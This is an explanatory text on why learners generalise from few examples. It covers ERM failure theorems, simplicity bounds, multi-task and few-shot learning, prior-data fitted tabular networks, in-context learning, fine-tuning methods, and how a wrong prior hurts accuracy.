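Diffusion models, a type of image generator, learn to remove noise from pictures, then produce new pictures by starting from pure noise. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained such networks, with 29,000 to 240 million weights, on between 512 and 8,192 small photographs of faces. They found a double descent, but the second minimum in error was higher than the first. Training pairs each photograph with many different noise patterns. The function that best fits all these noisy copies leads back to the training photographs, so a closer fit makes the model copy them. The largest networks still performed best when the researchers stopped training early.

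### A problem on which every minimiser fails

In all these examples, many rules fit the data equally well. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that a better way of choosing among such rules is not always enough to make ERM predict well. Their learner chooses a vector w of d numbers, with length at most 1. The loss on each example has slope at most 1 and is convex in w, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

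For every sample size n, Burla and Livni constructed such a problem with d = 6n. With probability at least one half over the draw of the sample, every w whose empirical risk is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an expected risk that exceeds the best possible by at least a constant that does not shrink as n grows. The empirical risk in this problem has only one exact minimiser, so the failure does not come from choosing badly among several.

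A different learner succeeds on the same problem. It minimises

Rₙ(w) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The penalty can make the learner give up an amount of order λ in risk. In return, it makes the minimum sharper, which limits the estimation error of the penalised problem to order 1/(λn). Setting λ to about 1/√n balances the two, so the average excess risk is of order 1/√n, whatever the dimension. With 100 examples, and leaving constants aside, the penalised learner may stop 0.1 above the lowest empirical risk. The theorem condemns rules within about 0.001 of it.

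Stopping gradient descent early can have the same effect. It reaches the 1/√n rate after n² steps of size n^(−3/2), which move it a total distance of at most order √n. If the step size times the number of steps reaches order n^(3/2), it can fit the sample closely enough to fail.

An older construction had only one minimiser, which failed, but its dimension was exponential in n, and some rules with very slightly higher empirical risk still predicted well. Another result used a dimension proportional to n, but showed only that some minimisers fail. The new theorem combines the stronger features of both and answers a question Feldman had left open.

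The result shows a larger gap between what can be learned and what ERM can learn than any in yes/no classification. There, ERM learns any learnable hypothesis space with close to the smallest possible number of examples. In Burla and Livni's problem, the sample contains enough information, but a learner can use it only by accepting a worse fit to the sample than it could achieve. Searching for the minimum more exactly therefore makes the predictions worse.

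This problem was constructed as a worst case, and minimising the empirical risk exactly does no harm on many other convex problems. The worst-case excess risk of ERM also shrinks with more data, since it is of order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. But the penalised learner succeeds on every problem of this kind, including those on which all near-exact minimisers fail, so its success cannot depend on minimisers being good in general.

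### Is simplicity the explanation?

Wilson argues that overparameterised networks need no new theory, and that a learner predicts well if it has a flexible hypothesis space and favours simple rules among those that fit. The effects seen in these networks also appear in other models. Wilson's penalised polynomial of degree 150 follows both simple and complicated patterns reasonably well, and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method for fitting functions, fits noisy image labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well, as Zhang and colleagues found for networks.

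Wilson derives a guarantee from the countable-hypothesis bound by giving each rule a weight that halves for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate that program's length in general, but the size of a compressed file containing the network gives an upper limit. The bound does not depend on the size of H, so a network's ability to fit random labels does not loosen it. Bounds of this kind have given informative guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

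Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the explanation is incomplete. In the classical theory, "simple" describes a whole hypothesis space, and a theorem links low capacity to a small gap between training error and expected risk. The newer accounts call a single rule simple because it has a low norm or a short description, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to good prediction. Whether a rule is simple also depends on the language used to describe it, since a rule that is short in one programming language may be long in another. They conclude that the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

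The countable-hypothesis bound applies to single rules, which makes it seem like the missing theorem, but its proof does not depend on the rules being simple. The bound would hold just as well if the clinic shuffled its 3.5 billion "and" rules and gave the largest weights to whichever came out on top. The weights add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 rules can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. A heavily weighted rule therefore belongs to a small group chosen in advance. Such a group is unlikely to contain a bad rule that fits by chance, and short programs can form one because there are few of them.

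Sterkenburg and colleagues are therefore right that simplicity itself does not tighten the bound. But their contrast with the classical theory is weaker than it looks, because neither theory can rule out a bad fit. A small hypothesis space may contain no good rule, and the heavily weighted rules may all fit badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about compression bounds, which are tight only if the rules that fit real data happen to be compressible.

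The bound is also loose when data is scarce. With 200 examples and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.25 requires a compressed file of at most 22 bits. Identifying one of the clinic's "and" rules takes 32 bits, and a neural network takes far more. With noisy labels, the bound stays loose even when data is plentiful. If a random 10% of labels are wrong, a rule that fits them all must contain a record of which ones are wrong, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The rule's description therefore grows in proportion to the sample, so the bound on expected risk never falls much below a third, even in the version for perfectly fitting rules. An interpolating learner may come close to the best rule's risk of 10%, but this bound is too loose to show that.

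We still need to explain why the preferences of neural networks suit so many real tasks. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that "the world is simple" is an adequate answer, and discuss more specific ones. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that natural images share statistical patterns that deep networks are good at exploiting. Teney and colleagues found that a standard type of network has a preference for simplicity that is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of measurements. On this view, a network trained on a small sample should do better with photographs than with a clinic's records.

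### Networks trained on small samples

Some large networks learn from very few photographs. In *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data*, Linse and Martinetz (2022) trained three image networks with 11 to 140 million weights from random weights, without augmentation or explicit regularisation. Every network reached zero training error. After training on 20 photographs each of aeroplanes and motorbikes, the largest could tell them apart with about 95% accuracy. With 20 photographs of each of 100 aircraft models, its accuracy was 37%, compared with 16% for the smallest network and 1% for guessing.

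The same networks did much worse on some other tasks. With about 42 photographs of each of 196 car models, the best of them reached 24%, while an older support vector machine with hand-designed features reached 69.5%. The networks also had prior knowledge built in. All three are convolutional, which means they apply the same filters at every position in an image. This suits photographs, in which an object can appear anywhere.

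Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, had reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that small networks are better when data is scarce. On a standard set of ten kinds of object, with 10 to 320 images of each, their plain convolutional networks beat a more elaborate design, ResNet-20, and the largest plain network did so by roughly 10 percentage points. ResNet-20 took the lead only at 1,280 images per class. But the largest plain network had more weights than ResNet-20 (398,000 against 273,000), so the number of weights cannot explain the difference. The plain networks also performed about equally well, although the largest had nearly 15 times as many weights as the smallest. Brigato and Iocchi recorded the highest test accuracy that each network reached during training, so all their figures are somewhat too high.

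*ML-based approach to classification and generation of structured light propagation* (2026) also found that the better design depends on the amount of data. It compared networks that classify patterns of laser light that has passed through turbulence. A simple convolutional network was slightly more accurate than the larger ResNet-18 with 25 examples per class, but ResNet-18 was more accurate with 50 and 75. In Linse and Martinetz's experiments, by contrast, the best network for a data set stayed the best at every sample size.

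For tables of measurements, the usual alternative to a deep network is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* (Xu, Kinfu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on 72 tables and on collections of images and sounds, with at most 10,000 training examples. Forests tended to be more accurate on the tables. They also did better on images and sounds when samples were small, but networks overtook them as the samples grew. For the tables, Xu and colleagues tuned both methods on each full data set and kept those settings for the smaller samples, which a researcher with only the small sample could not have done.

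Newer work still finds networks weak on small tabular data sets. Belucci, Lounici and Meziani (2025), in *AdaCap*, describe tree-based methods as dominant on such data, though their own training scheme, which includes a form of ridge regularisation, improved networks on small samples across 85 regression data sets. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) reports a harder case, a small set of clinical records with 14 possible diagnoses. Three networks diagnosed only 14–15% of patients correctly, and their agreement with the true diagnoses was 0.05–0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random forest did clearly better. Doubling the network's width or strengthening its regularisation made little difference, which suggests that the records contained too little information per diagnosis for networks to learn from.

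Forests also have difficulties when labels are very scarce. In *FORESTLLM*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) work with 4 to 48 labelled examples and point out that a decision tree chooses each split and makes each final prediction from only a handful of labels. The tree's built-in preference may suit tables well, but ERM within each branch still chooses among many candidates on very little evidence.

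The number of examples a network needs depends on the task and the network's design. *Machine Learning Models to Identify Promising Nested Antiresonance Nodeless Fiber Designs* (2026) trained a network to predict the performance of optical fibres from their design. With 1,500 examples or fewer, the network overfitted or training failed to converge, but with 1,819, the smallest size the paper examined further, it separated promising designs from poor ones acceptably. Linse and Martinetz's network needed only 40 photographs to separate aeroplanes from motorbikes, because that task is easier and convolution gave the network a preference suited to the task.

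## How much does knowledge learned from other tasks save?

The pharmacologist cut the clinic's requirement from 250 patients to 85 by naming the five features that can matter. If nobody can name them, the clinic may still find them in the records of other drugs. This works if the same five features govern the response to every drug, even when each drug has its own "and" rule.

### Sharing the cost of finding the features

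Suppose the clinic has records of m patients for each of T drugs. The learner chooses one set of five features for all the drugs, then one rule for each drug. It has C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to choose the features and 3⁵ = 243 rules for each drug, so there are 15,504 × 243ᵀ combinations. Call a combination bad if its expected risk, averaged over the T drugs, is above ε. A bad combination fits all mT patients with probability at most e^(−εmT), and the union bound gives

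m ≥ (ln 243 + (ln 15,504 + ln(1/δ)) / T) / ε

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, one drug needs 182 patients, ten drugs need 68 each and 100 drugs need 57 each. Every drug needs its own rule, so ln 243 stays in the formula however many drugs there are, but the term for choosing the features is divided by the number of drugs.

If a further drug depends on the same five features, and the learner has found them, that drug needs 85 patients, exactly as it did with the pharmacologist's advice. (The figure is above 57 because the clinic now wants 95% confidence about one particular drug instead of an average over 100.)

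Jonathan Baxter published a general theory of this kind in 2000. The number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/T, where T is the number of tasks, b measures the capacity of the space of shared features, and a measures the capacity of the rules that use them. Baxter treats the tasks as independent draws from one source, just as ordinary learning theory treats examples. There must therefore be enough old tasks to represent that source, and the new task must come from it too, so ten trials of blood-pressure drugs may be a poor guide to a trial of an antidepressant.

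Later theorems bound the error on the new task directly. Suppose the clinic wants to predict the fall in blood pressure from d features, but only k weighted combinations of them matter, and the same k matter for every drug. The learner estimates these combinations from T earlier trials with m patients each. It then fits just k coefficients to the n patients who took the new drug. If σ² is the variance of the noise, the excess error is at most about

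σ²·dk/(mT) + σ²·k/n

leaving out constants and logarithms. It takes dk numbers to describe the combinations, and all mT earlier patients help to estimate them. Only the n new patients help to estimate the k coefficients. Du and colleagues proved a bound of this form in 2020. Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, attributes a similar one to Tripuraneni and colleagues (2021), in a shortened version that omits m.

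With 18 features and 20 patients, least squares had an excess error of 18σ². If only two combinations of the features matter and the learner knows them exactly, the same formula gives 0.12σ². Learning the combinations from 30 earlier trials of 50 patients each adds roughly 36σ²/1,500, or 0.02σ², and learning them from only three such trials adds roughly 0.24σ². This comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because least squares is close to its worst case with 18 features and 20 patients, and a ridge penalty would also have reduced the error.

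Even with unlimited earlier trials, the error would still be about 0.12σ², because only data from patients who took the new drug can reduce the k/n part. The earlier trials also have to be varied, since if every earlier drug acted through the same combination, no number of trials would reveal the other.

### Training an embedding on other classes

Prototypical networks, which sorted the beetles from the moths earlier, split the learning in the same way. All tasks share the embedding f. For each class c of a new task, the learner averages the K embedded examples to get a prototype μ_c. It then assigns a new image x to the class whose prototype is nearest to f(x).

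Only f has weights to train, and other classes supply the data for that. Training consists of thousands of small practice tasks, called episodes. Each episode picks N source classes, computes prototypes from K images of each, and tests the network on further images of the same classes. The network turns distances into probabilities:

P(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − μ_c‖²) / (the sum of the same expression over all N classes)

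Training then adjusts f to raise the probability of the correct class. In the beetle example, the new image had squared distances of 5 and 18 from the two prototypes, so its probability of being a beetle is 1/(1 + e⁻¹³), or 99.9998%.

After enough episodes, f places images of the same class close together, and ideally does the same for classes that were not in its training data. The new task then requires only averaging each class's K embedded examples into a prototype. New examples still matter because the variance of a prototype falls as 1/K, and a prototype based on one photograph includes all of that photograph's peculiarities.

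### How far image benchmarks overstate few-shot ability

Few-shot benchmarks usually take the source classes and the new classes from one data set. In a bird benchmark, for example, researchers might train the embedding on some species and test it on others. The classes differ, but the photographs have similar backgrounds, colours and resolution. A laboratory with an unusual kind of image may have no such collection to train on. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured how much difference this makes.

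They used eight image data sets: music notation, Egyptian hieroglyphs, three collections of handwritten characters, medical scans of organs, and two sets of everyday photographs called CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet. They also compared three network designs. Prototypical networks compare a new image with class averages, matching networks compare it with the individual examples, and relation networks learn the measure of similarity as well. The tasks had 5 or 20 classes with 1, 5 or 10 examples of each. Each network had one of three kinds of preparation:

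- no pre-training, so it learned only from the few labelled examples of the task;
- pre-training on other classes from the same data set;
- pre-training on one of the other data sets.

The table shows how many percentage points pre-training added to accuracy. The row for the remaining six data sets can be calculated from the other rows.

| Images in the new task | Same data set | Another data set | Difference |
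|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 |
| miniImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 |
| Average of the other six | 40.6 | 28.6 | 12.0 |
| Average of all eight | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 |

A benchmark that pre-trains on the same data set therefore overstates the accuracy that a user with only other kinds of image can expect, by 9.66 points on average. For everyday photographs, the overstatement is only 2 or 3 points. But pre-training helped less there to begin with, and switching to another data set removed about a fifth of the gain, compared with three-tenths for the other six.

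Prototypical networks gained most from other data sets, improving by more than 30 points on several of the specialised collections. The gain was smaller in tasks with 20 classes, where it averaged 10 points and was negative for both sets of photographs.

Fine-tuning the network's weights on the new task's labelled examples removes part of the overstatement. It raised accuracy by an average of 7.69 points when the network had been pre-trained on a different data set, but by only 1.37 points when it had been pre-trained on the same one. In the first case, the gain grew from 3.80 points with one example per class to 10.15 with ten. In the second, fine-tuning with one example per class lowered accuracy by 0.45 points, possibly because the network overfitted.

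The exact size of the gap is uncertain. After fine-tuning, it is about 3 to 7 points, depending on which of the paper's averages one combines. For example, the gain from other-domain pre-training before fine-tuning is 20.35 points when averaged over every pairing of data sets, instead of 23.75. The networks were also well below the best published accuracy. On Omniglot, one of the character collections, same-domain pre-training reached 62.3% with five classes and one example of each, while the original 2017 paper on prototypical networks reported 98.8%. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues rescaled all images to 40 × 40 pixels and used only 4,000 training episodes, so the gap might be different with stronger networks.

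Pre-training did not need labels. The better of two label-free methods treats each source image as its own class. It uses several randomly cropped, tilted or recoloured copies of the image as labelled examples and trains the network to match the original to them. After fine-tuning, this method gained 27.71 points over no pre-training, compared with 27.97 for pre-training with real labels. The other method, which grouped similar images into 1,000 artificial classes, gained 24.98. A laboratory can therefore consider any large image collection as a source, even an unlabelled one.

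The choice of source mattered more than the labels. On average, pre-training on the best source gained 11.2 points more than pre-training on the worst, and in the most sensitive case 20.7 points more. For Omniglot tasks with 20 classes and five examples of each, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on the source. Pre-training on Omniglot itself gave 61.7%, so at least one other data set was a better source, possibly because Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character while some of the other collections have hundreds.

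Trying every source takes a lot of computation, so Galan-Cuenca and colleagues looked for ways to predict the best one. Preferring a source from the same broad category, such as handwriting for handwriting, came within 2.41 points of the best choice in the median case. A score that combined many measures of similarity came within 1.37 points. But they chose that score from seven candidates by how well it matched the measured gains, apparently on the same data sets, so it may perform worse on new ones.

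### Networks trained on invented tables

Hospitals rarely record the same features in the same way, so a clinic may find few trials from which to learn shared features. Prior-data fitted networks avoid this shortage by learning from invented tables. A network called TabPFN introduced the approach in 2023. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a company's report on its own networks, describes the usual procedure:

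1. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and computes each quantity in it as a random function of its causes.
2. The program uses some of these quantities as the columns of a table and another as the label.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives the table with some of the labels hidden. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability it gives to the hidden labels.
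4. After millions of tables, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table with known labels for some rows, and the network predicts the rest without further training.

The program in the first two steps defines the prior by making some relations between features and labels common and others rare. Its designers choose this prior before the network receives the user's data.

Training leads the network towards the predictions Bayes' rule would give, although the network never applies the rule explicitly. Suppose each invented drug has a response rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network sees three patients who all responded. ERM would estimate the response rate at 100%. But among invented drugs whose first three patients all respond, the fourth responds only 80% of the time, because some drugs with lower response rates also produce three responses in a row. The network's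 loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, and predicting 80% minimises the average loss. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for this prior, (3 + 1)/(3 + 2). For realistic tables the exact calculation is intractable, and the network approximates it.

A computer can generate as many source tasks as time allows, so T is no longer the limit. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, trained a network on about 35 million invented tables, which took the equivalent of 24.5 days on one graphics processor. But the invented tables may not resemble real ones closely enough. The same network performed substantially worse when trained on tables from an earlier program. Qu and colleagues designed the new program mostly without comparing variants on real data, partly because choosing the variant that scored best could have overfitted the data used for the comparison.

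Even networks with similar training can differ on unusual patterns. In one of Neuralk-AI's tests, the label depends on whether sin(50x) is positive, and a random 5% of labels are wrong. The company's Seldon network predicted 91.7% of labels correctly, close to the best possible 94.5%, while TabICLv2 predicted 50.0% correctly, no better than guessing.

### Results on large and small tables

These networks now lead the main rankings for tables, where ensembles of decision trees were long the strongest methods. In September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that that family of networks ranked first on all seven benchmarks it covered. One of them, TabArena, has 51 data sets. By 16 November, its ratings were 1,998 for LimiX-2, 1,971 for Kumo-Tabular and 1,904 for Seldon, which ranked fourth of 109 entries. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. On this scale, a lead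 of 400 points corresponds to winning ten comparisons out of 11, and a lead of nearly 1,000 to winning more than 99%.

Such rankings are a poor guide for a clinic with 20 patients. The 124 tables in Neuralk-AI's own benchmark have at least 500 rows each, and BeyondArena, another collection, labels a table "tiny" if it has fewer than 1,000 training rows. The pre-trained networks also do better in tests on smaller samples, but by varying amounts.

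Lenders use tabular data to predict what share of a loan they will lose if the borrower defaults. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared methods on four such data sets, cut to different sizes. The table gives the share of the variation in losses that each method explained.

| Method | 130 loans | 4,600 loans |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 45% | 58% |
| TabICLv2 | 41% | 58% |
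| CatBoost (decision trees) | 33% | 55% |

Linear regression explained 17% with 130 loans. Pre-training gave a large advantage when data was scarce and a small one when it was plentiful, as the theory predicts. The advantage was slight for predicting whether a borrower would default at all. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 70.0% of the time, against 67.7% for CatBoost and 67.3% for logistic regression. With fewer loans, the results were too noisy to separate the methods clearly.

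*Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) found a clearer benefit for classification in a study of childhood anaemia in 16 countries. TabPFN did better than three conventional methods when a country supplied fewer than about 200 training rows. In Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia, with almost no local data, its probability of ranking an anaemic child above a healthy one was 10 to 15 points higher than logistic regression's.

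TabBench-Bio, a collection of 46 biomedical data sets, allows only 100 training rows but up to 10,000 features. Kumo-Tabular has the highest rating, 1,240, compared with 1,193 for TabPFN-3.5 and 1,000 for the default random forest. Its 240-point lead over the random forest corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons, much less than the 99%-plus implied by its lead on TabArena. TabBench-Bio's tables have both fewer rows and more features, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

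Qu and colleagues ran the test closest to the clinic's situation, cutting 220 tables to 16 rows each. On the 101 yes/no tasks, the average ranks, where lower is better, were 4.00 for RealTabPFN-2.5, 4.11 for TabICLv2 and 4.49 for extra trees, a close relative of the random forest. The two networks were also ahead on the 119 numerical tasks. TabICLv2 had never trained on a table with fewer than 300 labelled rows, so a network trained on tiny tables might do better. Still, a slightly better average rank is a small gain from training on 35 million tables. With only 16 rows, most of the answer has to come from the prior, and a general prior over all kinds of table cannot replace a pharmacologist's knowledge of one drug.

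### Examples in a language model's prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. For instance, a user might write ten product reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled one for the model to label. This is called in-context learning, and prior-data fitted networks do the same with tables. The designers of a prior-data fitted network specify its prior explicitly, whereas a language model's prior comes from its training text.

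In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. Training text comes from many kinds of document, and predicting the next word requires inferring the kind of document. On this account, the examples in a prompt raise the probability of the tasks that fit them, just as patient records raise the probability of some rules. A model could then manage with very few examples, because it would only have to identify a task it had already learned.

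Experiments by Raventós and colleagues (2023), who trained small transformers on linear regression problems, partly support this. When the training problems included only a few different tasks, the networks predicted like a Bayesian learner whose prior contained exactly those tasks. With enough tasks, they predicted like ridge regression, which also works on tasks outside the training set. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a Gaussian prior over every possible task, but not the best answer for the finite list of tasks in the training data. The networks' behaviour was therefore close to Bayesian, but for a broader prior than their training data implied.

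Wang also describes a proof that transformers can represent the algorithms of classical few-shot learners through in-context learning. The proof covers only what the architecture can do, so experiments are needed to show whether a particular language model does this.

When the order of the examples does not matter, a Bayesian learner's prediction must stay the same on average if it updates on data generated from that prediction, because such data contains no new information. After three responses from three patients, the learner in the earlier example predicts an 80% chance that the next patient will respond. Suppose it generates a fourth patient's outcome from this prediction and updates. Its new prediction is 5/6 if that patient responds and 4/6 if not, so the average is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that large language models violated this property in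 several experiments, so the models were not exact Bayesian learners on those tasks.

Min and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. This suggests that the examples mainly helped the models recognise the kind of task and the format of the answers. The result fits a Bayesian learner whose strong prior lets it identify a familiar task from a few hints. It fits less well with the idea that the models learned the rule itself from those examples. The Bayesian account covers both recognising a known task and learning a new one, but the two may require very different numbers of examples.

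For a table with an unfamiliar rule, a language model's broad prior is worth little beyond the first few rows. Qu and colleagues gave language models and TabICLv2 the same small samples from nine classification tables and averaged the accuracy:

| Labelled rows | Claude Opus 4.6 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.6% | 51.5% |
| 16 | 54.1% | 58.6% |
| 64 | 60.6% | 65.9% |

With eight rows, Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of TabICLv2 by only 2 points on nine tables. Doubling the sample to 16 rows raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by half a point and TabICLv2's by 7 points. Larger versions of Qwen3.5, another language model, did better than smaller ones, but all were less accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 at every sample size. Stronger language models have appeared since, so TabICLv2 may now overtake the best language model at a different number of rows.

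### Fine-tuning without losing what the model knew

Fine-tuning begins with the pre-trained weights, θ₀, and adjusts them to fit the new examples. A learner can keep the new weights θ close to θ₀ by minimising

Rₙ(θ) + λ·‖θ − θ₀‖²

which amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on θ₀. In the example of the blood measurement, if trials of similar drugs had shown an average change of 3, the laboratory's four imaginary readings would be 3 instead of zero. Without the penalty or early stopping, training on few examples can move the weights far from θ₀ and discard much of what pre-training had contributed.

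Another approach limits how the pre-trained model can change. LoRA, a method developed for language models, leaves the original weights fixed and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but a correction of rank 8 has only 65,536 adjustable numbers. The hypothesis space is much smaller and centred on the pre-trained model.

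Robots are a demanding test because each training example is a recorded demonstration of a physical task. *PriorVLA* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts π₀.₅, a pre-trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It keeps one copy of the part that generates movements frozen and trains a second copy on the new task. Small trainable components pass information to the second copy from the frozen copy and from the part that interprets images and language. This method updates about a quarter as many weights as ordinary fine-tuning.

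The tests covered eight real tasks, such as inserting a peg and hanging a towel. In the changed conditions, the lighting, background, object positions and table height all differed from training.

| Demonstrations per task | Conditions | Success of fine-tuned π₀.₅ | Success of PriorVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Familiar | 24% | 48% |
| 10 | Changed | 10% | 32% |
| 100–300 | Familiar | 69% | 81% |
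| 100–300 | Changed | 41% | 57% |

The benefit varied between tasks. With ten demonstrations and familiar conditions, success at placing a ring rose from 30% to 75%, but success at arranging cups rose only from 10% to 15%. In simulation with the largest training sets, PriorVLA no longer had an advantage in familiar conditions, where it succeeded 88% of the time and π₀.₅ 89%. It still did better in changed conditions, by 65% to 59%.

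Guo and colleagues also checked how much of the gain came from the frozen knowledge. On six simulated tasks in changed conditions, the full method succeeded 49% of the time. Success fell to 43% when they gave the frozen copy random weights, to 44% when they instead let the copy train, and to 28% when they removed the components that passed information between the parts. Preserving the pre-trained weights therefore helped, but the model also needed a good way to use them on the new task.

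Training fewer weights was not enough by itself. On the same six tasks, LoRA succeeded 79% of the time in familiar conditions, slightly more often than PriorVLA. In changed conditions, it succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the entire part of the model that interprets images and language reduced success to 35% in familiar conditions and 14% in changed ones.

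Better use of pre-trained knowledge also did not make up for having at most a tenth as many demonstrations. On the real robots, PriorVLA with ten demonstrations per task succeeded 48% of the time in familiar conditions and 32% in changed ones, compared with 69% and 41% for ordinary fine-tuning with 100 to 300 demonstrations per task.

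## What happens when prior knowledge is missing or wrong?

When the laboratory estimated a drug's average effect θ, its prior was worth four extra readings, but only on average over many drugs. For a single drug, the benefit depends on how far θ lies from zero, the centre of the prior. With n readings, the mean squared error is (4n + 16θ²)/(n + 4)² with the prior and 4/n without it, so the prior helps only if

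θ² < 2 + 4/n

With four readings, the prior helps only if θ is within √3, or about 1.7, of zero. Even if drug effects follow the prior exactly, about one drug in 12 falls outside this range, and the laboratory would do better on that drug without the prior. The table compares a drug with no effect and one with an effect of 3.

| Readings | Error without the prior | Error with the prior, true effect 0 | Error with the prior, true effect 3 |
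|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 0.0107 |

If the true effect is 3, the laboratory needs ten readings with the prior to do as well as with four readings and no prior. With 400 readings, the same wrong prior raises the error by only 7%. A prior is useful when data is scarce, but there is then too little data to correct the prior if it is wrong.

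A more confident prior helps more when it is accurate but does more harm when it is wrong. Reducing the prior's variance from 1 to 0.25 lowers the error with four readings to 0.04 for a drug with no effect, but raises it to 5.8 for a drug with an effect of 3.

Enough readings will outweigh this prior because it gives every value of θ some weight. If the laboratory had instead ruled out effects above 1, its estimate could never exceed 1. For a drug with an effect of 3, the squared error would stay at 4 or more, however many readings the laboratory took.

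### Networks that differ only in their prior

In most real problems, researchers can't calculate a break-even point because they don't know the truth. They can still change the prior, hold everything else fixed and compare the results. Prior-data fitted networks suit this kind of experiment because their prior comes from the program that generates their synthetic training tables.

In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained 12 versions of the same small network, each on 40,000 synthetic tables from a different program. They gave every version the same number of training steps and tested it on 52 real classification tasks. The scores below measure how often a network ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5.

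| Source of the invented tables | 21 TabArena tasks | 31 OpenML-CC18 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN program | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| First TabICL program | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 program | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| New program, mixed mechanisms only | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| New program, all components | 0.819 | 0.825 |

Every version received the same labelled rows from the real tables, but the one with the original TabPFN prior barely beat guessing on the second collection. The component that helped most was mixing mechanisms within a table, so that a neural network might generate some columns and decision trees others. The complete program also added missing values, outliers and misleading features, but did no better overall. Bouadi and colleagues suggest that 40,000 tables were too few to learn from so much variety. Full-sized networks train on millions, so these scores partly reflect how quickly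 a network learns from each prior, and longer training might narrow the differences.

The tables invented by the TabICLv2 program matched four real tables more closely in the values of individual columns, while those invented by the new program matched them more closely in the correlations between columns. The new program also produced better predictors. This suggests that realistic relations between columns matter more than realistic values within them, although a comparison of two programs is weak evidence.

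Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for gaps in the prior of TabPFN v2, a trained network. They searched for settings of a table generator at which the network did much worse than the best of several standard methods, such as random forests. They made this comparison because a search for high error alone would have found tables that no method can predict. They then trained the network on 90,000 more tables, about 1% of the number in its original training, concentrating on those settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score rose from 0.748 to 0.817 on one collection of real tasks and from 0.903 to 0.930 on another. The comparison was with the network before the extra training, so some of the gain may come from training longer.

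A hand-chosen prior can do better or worse than a learned one, depending on the problem. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with a Gaussian process on standard test functions. A Gaussian process's prior is its kernel, a formula for how similar the outputs should be at two nearby points. The default kernel favours very smooth functions. The table shows results for two functions, each with ten inputs and little noise. An error of 1 is about what a learner would get by always predicting the average.

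| Function | Training points | Gaussian process | TabPFN v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 |
| Griewank | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| Rosenbrock | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 |

The default kernel suited the Griewank function so well that 100 points were almost enough. It suited the Rosenbrock function poorly, and quadrupling the data reduced the error by only about a quarter. The wrong prior in the laboratory's example faded quickly because 400 readings are plenty for estimating one number, but 400 points are still scarce for a function of ten inputs. Johnson and colleagues greatly reduced the error by switching to a kernel that also estimates from the data how smooth the function is.

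### When borrowed knowledge lowers accuracy

Negative transfer occurs when knowledge from another task makes a learner less accurate. This happened to the prototypical networks that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues pre-trained on other kinds of image before tasks with 20 classes of everyday photographs. Suppose the laboratory has thousands of readings for an older drug and uses their average as its estimate for a new one. The squared error of that estimate is the square of the difference between the two drugs' effects. The average of n readings for the new drug has an expected squared error of 4/n. With four readings, borrowing helps if the effects differ by less than 1, but with 100 readings they must differ by less than 0.2. A source that helps when data is scarce can therefore do harm once there is more data, unless the learner uses the new data to correct it.

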